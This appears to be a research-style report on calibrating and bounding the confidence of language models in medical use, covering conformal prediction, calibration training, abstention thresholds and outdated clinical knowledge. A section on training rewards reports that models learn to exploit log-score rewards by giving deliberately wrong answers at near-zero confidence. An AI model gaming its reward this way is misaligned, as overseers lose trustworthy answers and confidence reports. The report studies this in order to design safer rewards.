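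Byun and colleagues tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on their medical image questions. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions averaged 0.419. Platt scaling cut it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035, while the best prompt they tried reduced it only to 0.356. The remaining error depends on how the answers are binned. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it was about 0.10 after either correction.

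Platt scaling does not change AUROC if its slope a is positive, because it keeps the answers ranked in the same order. Changing that order requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model's answer was grounded in the image, and AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 7.3 on open-ended questions.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

A corrected confidence score still leaves the doctor with one answer that may be wrong. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and fixes how often the set contains the right one. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a target of 90%:

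1. Collect 99 calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each question, take the probability the model gave the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high result means the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.90, rounded up if necessary.
4. If that result is 0.85, keep every option on a new question whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

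Suppose a model gives a breathless patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, 6% of heart failure and 4% of a clot in the lung. Only pneumonia reaches the 15% threshold, so the set contains one diagnosis. For a second patient, the model gives pneumonia 45%, heart failure 30%, a clot 20% and asthma 5%. The set now contains the first three diagnoses, like a short differential diagnosis.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a bad model will produce larger sets for the same coverage.

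Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability: shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would make no difference to their joint probabilities. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, state the guarantee as

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where X is the question, Y the right answer, C the set and α the accepted error rate, here 10%.

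#### What the 90% covers

The probability is an average over new cases like the calibration cases, and over the different sets of calibration cases the hospital could have collected. With any one set of 99 questions, the long-run coverage is usually between 83% and 95%. With 999 questions, the range narrows to about 88–92%.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each patient or specialty separately. If 90% of the questions are about common diseases and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the remaining questions could contain it only 45% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. Mariya found smaller differences between subjects. With Qwen and a 90% target, coverage by subject ranged from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. The lowest figure was for the 128 Arabic surgery questions, which are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

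Sets with one option, which a doctor is most likely to act on without checking, also fell short. They were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

A hospital can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) used a related method that limits the share of errors among accepted outputs. GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. Only 2.3% of the extractions were wrong overall, so a single cutoff with a 5% error limit accepted all of them. But about a quarter of the extractions from the sections on use in children were wrong. With a separate cutoff for each type of section, the method rejected every extraction from those sections and 60% of those from the sections on drug interactions.

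Their results on radiology reports also show that the error rate can exceed the guaranteed limit. With a 10% limit, about 12% of the extractions accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong. The method chose the cutoff at which errors in the calibration data just met the limit, which left no margin for chance variation.

#### Large sets and missing answers

In Mariya's study, coverage came within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings: two models, two languages, three targets, and probabilities with and without temperature scaling. This is reassuring about the code but says little about clinical use, because random splits of one exam make the calibration and test questions alike by design. The size of the sets is more informative. This table gives the results for a 90% target with scaled probabilities, next to the error rate when the model simply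 gives its top answer:

| Model and language | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option | Error on all questions | Error on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% | 63.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | 69.2% | 54.3% |

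Someone who knew no medicine could reach 90% coverage by keeping a random 90% of the options, so the sets from Jais were hardly better than chance. Answering only the most confident fifth of the questions worked well for Qwen in English and poorly elsewhere, because it depends on discrimination. (How to choose a threshold for abstaining is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

More accurate models would do much better. A model that gets 91% of exam questions right, as GPT-5 did on Boie and colleagues' test, reaches 90% coverage with one answer per question. A hospital would then want a stricter target, which requires more calibration data. A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration questions, because with fewer the rule has to keep every answer option.

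Free text adds another limit because there is no fixed list of options. The usual approach samples several answers and builds the set from those. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that if none of the samples is right, no cutoff can put the right answer in the set. If this happens on 12% of the calibration questions, the method can't guarantee 90% coverage. A model that always repeats the old metformin rule would fail in this way, because "continue" would never appear among its answers.

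### Training a model to state better confidence

Both corrections above leave the model's weights unchanged. Developers can also change the weights through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Instruction tuning can encourage overconfidence, and so does rewarding only correct answers, because a confident error then receives the same reward as a hesitant one.

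Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, instead rewarded the stated confidence c with log(c) when the answer was right and log(1 − c) when it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

$$p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c)$$

The slope of the expected log score with respect to the stated confidence c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only when c equals the true probability p. A model therefore scores best by stating the true probability, as with the Brier score.

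After calibration training on trivia, but not on medical questions, Llama-3-8B's ECE on MedQA fell from 0.448 to 0.115, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Its ECE on trivia was 0.023, so some of the benefit did not carry over to medicine. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations lost more, with an ECE of 0.019 on trivia and 0.210 on MedQA.

#### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

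Bani-Harouni and colleagues held each answer fixed when rewarding the confidence, so training couldn't affect accuracy. Rewarding the answer and the confidence together is riskier, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with the chance of being right. Adding 1 point to the logarithmic reward doesn't work as well:

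| Chance of being right | Expected reward, 1 point plus Brier | Expected reward, 1 point plus logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |

When the reward uses a logarithmic score, a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that models learn to exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets. They also prove that the safe rewards are those that are proper and give a right answer at near-zero confidence at least as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence.

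Some of the safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments these tended to produce more cautious models. This caution may suit medicine, where an overconfident error usually does more harm, but the experiments used general reading questions and mathematics.

After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 on its training task, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. Across six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with their reward and 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone. The model's ECE on those six sets was 0.40 before either kind of training, so rewarding correctness alone made its calibration worse.

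*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about medical images, using a reward that ties confidence to correctness. It reports the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the methods compared on three benchmarks. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting-style reward to train the confidence of a clinical decision-making agent.

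#### Metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim instead for what they call faithful calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence should match its internal confidence. They estimate internal confidence from how consistently the model gives the same answer.

The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence. The program measures the share F of sentences whose score is close to the internal estimate, and then asks the model to predict that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

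$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{measured}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If 80% of the sentences were scored as faithful and the model predicted 50%, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a correct prediction. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the benefit of training on one dataset carried over to other tasks.

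However, a faithful score can accompany a wrong answer. If a model gives the outdated metformin answer in every sample, a faithful score would be near 100%. The reward includes separate terms for correctness and for calibration against the answer key, but those help only if the key is current.

### Why corrections and guarantees fail when cases change

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels but overconfident on radiology reports, so raising the temperature would help with the reports but make most of the label scores worse. Part of this difference may come from how the answers were marked, since an LLM judged the label extractions while the radiology extractions had to match physicians' annotations exactly.

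Conformal coverage degrades in the same way. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several. The drop may be smaller between related subjects. Kumar and colleagues found only small deviations between clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, but coverage fell to 83% when they moved from computer science to business ethics.

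The best medical evidence comes from conventional classifiers, not language models. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, coverage fell from 90% to 84% on images from a different source. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, the target was 95%, but coverage was only about 85% on pancreatic cancers from another group of patients, even with a correction for the shift.

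Recalibrating on local cases can restore coverage, but it can also leave fewer cases with a single diagnosis. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one model's coverage was only 75% on eye scans from a new dataset. Calibrating on 10% of the new cases brought it back to 95%, but the share of scans with a single diagnosis dropped from 95% to 21%.

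#### A change in the software

The guarantee can fail if the model's settings change, even when the patients and questions stay the same. Suppose a hospital sets its 15% cutoff while the model runs at temperature 2. Option B in the earlier example has a probability of 21%, so it stays in the set. If the supplier then switches to temperature 1, B falls to 11% and drops out, and the set misses the right answer whenever that answer is B.

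Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small models. They varied the temperature and the quantization (how coarsely the weights are stored to save memory). On a difficult general exam, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they didn't. With other exams and settings, coverage fell only mildly or even exceeded the target, so a hospital can't predict the effect without testing. One defence is to calibrate under every setting the supplier might use and keep the most cautious cutoff, which makes the prediction sets larger.

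#### A change in the guidelines

To handle changed questions, Lin and colleagues give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This improved coverage but made the prediction sets modestly larger. The method uses a batch of new questions without their answers, so it can correct for a different mix of patients or topics but can't detect when the answer to the same question has changed. Wang and colleagues got more useful sets under distribution shift by scoring answers with signals from inside the network, but they say this doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

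In the earlier example of the man with a creatinine of 1.5, a model might assign 97% to the outdated answer "stop" and at most 3% to "continue". With a 15% cutoff, the set contains only "stop". This set is wrong under the 2016 label, and it looks especially certain because it contains a single answer.

Overall coverage would barely reveal the problem. If new guidelines reverse the answers to 2% of questions and the sets miss all of those, coverage falls only from 90% to about 88%, which is within the normal variation for a small calibration set. Recalibrating against an updated answer key would bring the average back to 90%, mostly by adding options to other questions' sets. The man's set would still contain only "stop" unless the cutoff fell to 3% or lower. Regular checks after deployment therefore have to measure coverage separately for questions whose guidance has recently changed.

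## When should a model ask for more information or decline to answer?

A model should decline to answer when the expected harm of answering outweighs the drawbacks of referring the question to someone else. This depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much good a right answer would do, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how serious the drawbacks of a referral are.

### Deriving the threshold

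Let b be the benefit of a right answer, h the harm of a wrong one and r the cost of a referral, all in the same units. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth bp − h(1 − p) on average, and referring the question is worth −r. Answering is better when

$$bp - h(1-p) > -r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h-r}{b+h}$$

With b = 1, h = 9 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 8.5/10, or 0.85. If referrals have no downside (r = 0), it rises to 0.9. If a three-month waiting list for the nearest specialist raises r to 3, it falls to 0.6.

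The formula requires using the true probability that the answer is correct, which may differ from the model's stated confidence. A model that states 92% confidence but is right 75% of the time clears the 0.85 threshold, but its answers have an average value of 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.5, which is three times the loss from a referral.

Besides answering or referring, a model can ask for more information. Suppose the chart has no kidney test and the model has a 60% chance of being right about metformin. Answering now is worth 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3. If waiting for the test subtracts 0.2 and the result raises the chance to 95%, asking is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is better than answering now or referring. If the test would leave the chance at 60%, asking only delays the referral. A low confidence score doesn't show whether the test would help.

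### Error against the share of questions answered

An evaluator can rank a model's answers by confidence and plot the error rate among the questions answered against the share answered. Researchers call this plot a risk–coverage curve. As the model declines more questions, the error rate falls quickly if the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones well, and stays nearly flat if they don't.

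Take Model B from the earlier example, which gave 80 answers 95% confidence and the other 20 answers 60%. With the values above, three policies compare like this:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Referred | Error among answers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15% | −50 |
| Refer the 20 least confident | 72 | 8 | 20 | 10% | −10 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | None given | −50 |

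Referring everything is as bad as answering everything. The middle policy, which refers 20 questions, is better than both, even though the model would have got 13 of those questions right. A curve that shows only errors leaves out these unnecessary referrals, so a system appears to keep improving as it becomes more cautious.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) gives an early medical example of withholding uncertain answers. The model, Flan-PaLM, answered each MedQA question 41 times, and the researchers withheld its answer when agreement among the 41 was low. When they withheld 45% of the answers, the rest were 82.5% accurate. At the values used here, those remaining answers would still be worth an average of −0.75 each, less than a referral. Newer models exceed that accuracy on MedQA without declining any questions, so the harder problem now is questions that nobody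 could answer as written.

### Questions with no right answer

Griot and colleagues built their test, MetaMedQA, mainly from US licensing exam questions. They changed 115 questions so that "None of the above" was the correct choice. Other questions were unanswerable because they depended on a missing image or detail, or concerned an organ that does not exist. For these, the correct choice was to admit not knowing. All twelve models struggled to recognise when they could not answer.

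*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, 2025) found that models often picked the intended answer to questions about the invented organ by using shallow cues and test-taking strategies. A model can therefore score points on an ordinary exam without knowing the subject.

In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* ran two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions:

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
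|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's calibration and discrimination look respectable, but it missed about 37 of the 115 questions with no correct option. The 115 questions made up 8% of the test but about 18% of the model's errors.

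The reanalysis concludes that self-knowledge is a set of separable abilities. Results from two models are weak evidence for this, because the stronger model did better on every measure, as it would if there were only one ability. The best hint of separate abilities is that GPT-4.1-nano was better at spotting unanswerable questions than at spotting missing answers, while GPT-5.5 was better at spotting missing answers.

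*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions, then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and tested them again.

| Model | ECE on original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence after the change | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
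|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.040 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.171 | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.193 | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.489 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was by far the best calibrated on the original questions, but it chose the abstention option half as often as GPT-4o, and its ECE rose to 0.600. It still made the fewest highly confident errors, because its average confidence dropped by 12 points. About three-quarters of its wrong answers had confidence of 80% or less, so a cutoff at 80% would have stopped most of them. But GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%, so the same cutoff would probably have blocked many right answers too.

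The wording of the new option may have made GPT-5 look worse than it is. If a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and the options are A, D and K, the right answer is missing but the information is sufficient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) used a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that it might apply. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer on 25% to 41% of 200 altered MedMCQA questions, compared with GPT-5's 81% in the other study. These models were also newer than GPT-5, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the wording.

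Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that giving models an explicit option to abstain consistently led to safer behaviour, while larger models and more advanced prompts brought little improvement.

Outside medicine, *MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) compared 12 leading models with 460 people on seven tasks that involved monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Accuracy didn't predict these skills, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. A hospital that has measured only a model's ECE therefore doesn't know whether the model will notice that a kidney test is missing.

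### Missing patient information

Patients rarely send multiple-choice questions, so Afrasyab also tested free conversation. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether each model noticed the gap. LLMs from the other three companies judged each model's replies. They found that Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the gap and answered confidently in 8% of its replies, compared with 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

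The true rates could be higher. In a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians judged that 52% handled the missing information appropriately, while the LLM judges accepted 66% to 84%. GPT-5.5 was especially lenient when grading its own replies, rating only 14% as overconfident. However, the deletions were crude. Of the 33 prompts used for the sample, 24 ended mid-word and 14 were still answerable.

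Warning a model that information may be missing barely changes its confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings of increasing strength to their original questions, and the strongest told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but I think the models were right to keep their confidence, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy barely changed.

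#### Checking the findings behind a diagnosis

A more useful approach is to work out which facts are missing. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, propose a method called MedConf, which

1. has an LLM make a diagnosis from what the patient has said,
2. retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical texts,
3. has the LLM turn them into a list of expected findings, each with a level of importance, and
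4. has the LLM label each finding as supported, missing or contradictory, and combine the labels into a score from 0 to 100.

In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the LLM suggests appendicitis. The fever supports this diagnosis, but more decisive findings are missing, so the score is 30. The list of missing findings also suggests what to ask next.

Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 cases from three datasets, showing the models between 1% and 100% of each case. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the amount of information. The team also implemented 27 existing methods, only 11 of which work on a closed model like GPT-4.1. MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.672 to 0.796, and it beat the best existing method by 0.02 to 0.11 in all six combinations of model and dataset.

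They also let the scores control simulated consultations, in which a program kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold:

| Confidence score | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

MedConf matched the accuracy of stated confidence with 29% fewer utterances. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since a score that generally runs high will pass it sooner. An accuracy of 36% is far too low for a clinic. Another weakness is that MedConf checks only the leading diagnosis. Stomach pain, nausea and fever fit gastroenteritis as well as appendicitis, and a finding that supports both shouldn't add much confidence in either.

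#### Spotting a vague question before answering it

*Mind the Ambiguity* checks whether a question is ambiguous before the model answers it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones by leaving out context, using less specific words or adding mild contradictions. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of four open models to tell the two versions apart.

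The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.887 to nearly 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier and the answer together took 1.2 seconds per question, while semantic entropy took 10.4. In one example, a user asked how to treat an itchy red rash. The question got an ambiguity score of 0.82, so the program asked for details. When the user added that the rash had appeared after they tried a new lotion, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

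To measure the benefit of asking for clarification, the researchers gave the models only vague questions and replaced each one with its clear original if the score passed 0.5. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points, ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points in individual tests. This is probably close to a best case, because real patients won't reply with a complete exam question. The test also included no clear questions, so a program that asked for clarification every time would have done at least as well.

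The classifier also needs to be tested on real messages, because its nearly perfect AUROC may come partly from recognising GPT-4o's rewriting style. It assesses only how a question is worded, and Liu and colleagues note that it can't detect when a clearly phrased question is based on wrong medical information.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Most of these tools try to compensate for models that answer too readily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the field has trained models to do this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula above, b = 1, h = 0 and r = 0, so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Developers choose among models partly by their benchmark scores, which favours the ones that guess.

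Kalai and colleagues argue that even error-free training text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. They also argue that later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but that right-or-wrong grading discourages this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

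For example, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The training study by Damani and colleagues described earlier adds experimental support, since rewarding only correct answers worsened calibration on other tasks.

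#### The proposed remedy

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. With h = 9, b = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9, so a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing.

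*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard that made it answer twice and decline if the answers conflicted. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

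The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to make it suitably cautious.

#### Replies and limits

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but lists other causes of overconfidence. Human raters and automated graders may reward confident, detailed answers even when those answers are wrong, and fine-tuning can push a model's probabilities toward extremes. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the problem. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they can reward a well-judged "I don't know" even if public leaderboards do not.

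Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is also difficult. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching it to real-world harm is impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the use and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary confidence threshold is fair if the question states it. A hospital, however, can estimate the harm for a particular decision and test the model at the corresponding threshold.

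The scheme works less well when patient information is missing. It sorts replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hedges, follow-up questions and differences in how serious an error is. "What is his eGFR?" is often the best reply to a question about metformin, but it would score zero, the same as "I don't know".

Penalties for wrong answers also work only when the model is uncertain. If a model assigns a 97% probability to the outdated metformin rule, then by its own estimate it would score best by giving that answer, as long as the penalty is below about 32 points.

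## How does the medical knowledge inside a model go out of date?

Part of a model's medical knowledge is already out of date by its cutoff date, because much of the training text on any topic predates the latest revision to the recommendations. How outdated the model is on a particular recommendation depends on how recently it changed and how much people wrote about it before and after the change.

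### Why old recommendations outweigh new ones

Unless developers favour newer text, training treats a sentence from 2010 the same as one from 2020. Suppose 1,000 passages in the training text say whether a man with a creatinine of 1.5 can take metformin, and 970 of them repeat the pre-2016 rule that he cannot. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of 97%. The model is then well calibrated as a predictor of text, but its answer about metformin is out of date.

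Dates can help a little, because a model can learn that passages from 2019 tend to contain the new rule. But a textbook from 2012 has no warning that its advice will change, and patients rarely mention a year in their questions.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for this imbalance by searching the published training text of OLMo 2 for the titles of thousands of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Newer reviews had fewer mentions on average, probably because older ones have had longer to spread across the web. Old sources also appear in models' answers. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* reports that one neurology answer cited a 2010 brain death protocol that no longer matches current guidance.

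Models often fail to recognise even explicit retractions. A journal's retraction notice doesn't alter the copies, news stories and citations already in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers from various fields. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs, yet the models recognised only 12% to 18% as retracted. The test may understate what the models had learned, because they often replied that the abstract gave no sign of a retraction, as if asked only to inspect the text.

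Three other papers in the study had titles beginning "RETRACTED:", and the models, given the full text, identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. A label in the text works well, but older copies of retracted papers and old guidelines don't have one.

Some guideline revisions leave a model with a gap in its knowledge rather than a wrong answer. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, sorted 1,709 guideline revisions into 12 kinds. The largest group was new recommendations, with 541. If a model missed one of these, the gap may show up as uncertainty. The other kinds include changes to doses, thresholds and eligible groups, where the model may have learned a specific answer that is now wrong.

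Some fields also change much faster than others. Huang, Quan and colleagues had experts recheck questions based on 2024 cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). The answers still matched current guidance for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer.

### A lung cancer stage that changed in 2025

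Doctors stage lung cancer with the TNM system, in which T describes the tumour, N its spread to lymph nodes and M its spread to distant organs. Together the three codes give a stage from I to IV, which helps determine treatment.

Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5 cm tumour (T2a), cancer in several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side as the tumour (N2), and no distant spread (M0). Under the eighth edition of the lung cancer staging system, this was stage IIIA. The ninth edition divides N2 into N2a, for one group of nodes (a "station"), and N2b, for more than one, so the patient is now T2aN2bM0, stage IIIB. *Imaging patterns and recommendations for diagnosis, staging, and management of lung cancer* gives 1 January 2025 as the date the ninth edition took effect.

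*Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* lists the regroupings:

| Tumour and nodes | Eighth edition | Ninth edition |
|---|---|---|
| T1 N1 | IIB | IIA |
| T1 N2a | IIIA | IIB |
| T1 N2b | IIIA | IIIA |
| T2 N2a | IIIA | IIIA |
| T2 N2b | IIIA | IIIB |
| T3 N2a | IIIB | IIIA |
| T3 N2b | IIIB | IIIB |

N2 disease was split into N2a and N2b because survival differs between the two groups. *Prognostic impact of stage reclassification and N2 subclassification in the ninth edition* reports that, in the international data behind the new edition, about 42% of patients with N2a disease were alive after five years, compared with 31% of those with N2b.

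The training text contains far more material based on the old rule than on the new one. The N categories had stayed the same since 1992, according to *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification*, so more than three decades of papers, textbooks and hospital reports treat N2 as a single category. A model that learned from them will probably answer "IIIA", because under the old rule the number of stations containing cancer doesn't matter. The same model can also assign too high a stage, putting a T1 N2a cancer in IIIA when it now belongs in IIB.

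Huang and colleagues say that stage IIIA favours drug treatment followed by surgery, whereas N2b disease and stage IIIB favour treatment without surgery, commonly chemotherapy and radiotherapy together. If they are right, using the outdated stage could lead to an operation that doesn't help the patient.

Nakajima and Eapen (2026), in *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making*, advise using the split between N2a (one affected lymph node station) and N2b (several) to judge whether surgeons can remove the cancer completely, rather than to decide who is eligible for drug treatment around surgery. They point out that the main trials of this treatment included patients with several affected stations, so people with N2b disease may benefit from it too. A model that answers "IIIA" is therefore most likely to do harm by not addressing how many stations are affected.

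The old rule still matters for reading records. A chart from 2023 that puts this patient in stage IIIA was correct when the doctor wrote it, so a model that summarises the patient's history needs both rules and the dates when each applied.

### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues built a test from reviews whose conclusions had changed. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question–answer pairs. Two annotators checked 100 of them and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

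Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These 512 questions form MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked all of their verdicts by hand. In 2011, for example, Cochrane said better studies were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent urinary infections in susceptible children. In its 2019 update, it said the antibiotics may reduce repeat infections, though the benefit may be small.

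Eight models answered the questions from memory. The researchers scored the answers against the old verdicts and against the latest ones. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and averaged it over the three possible verdicts.

| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
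| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

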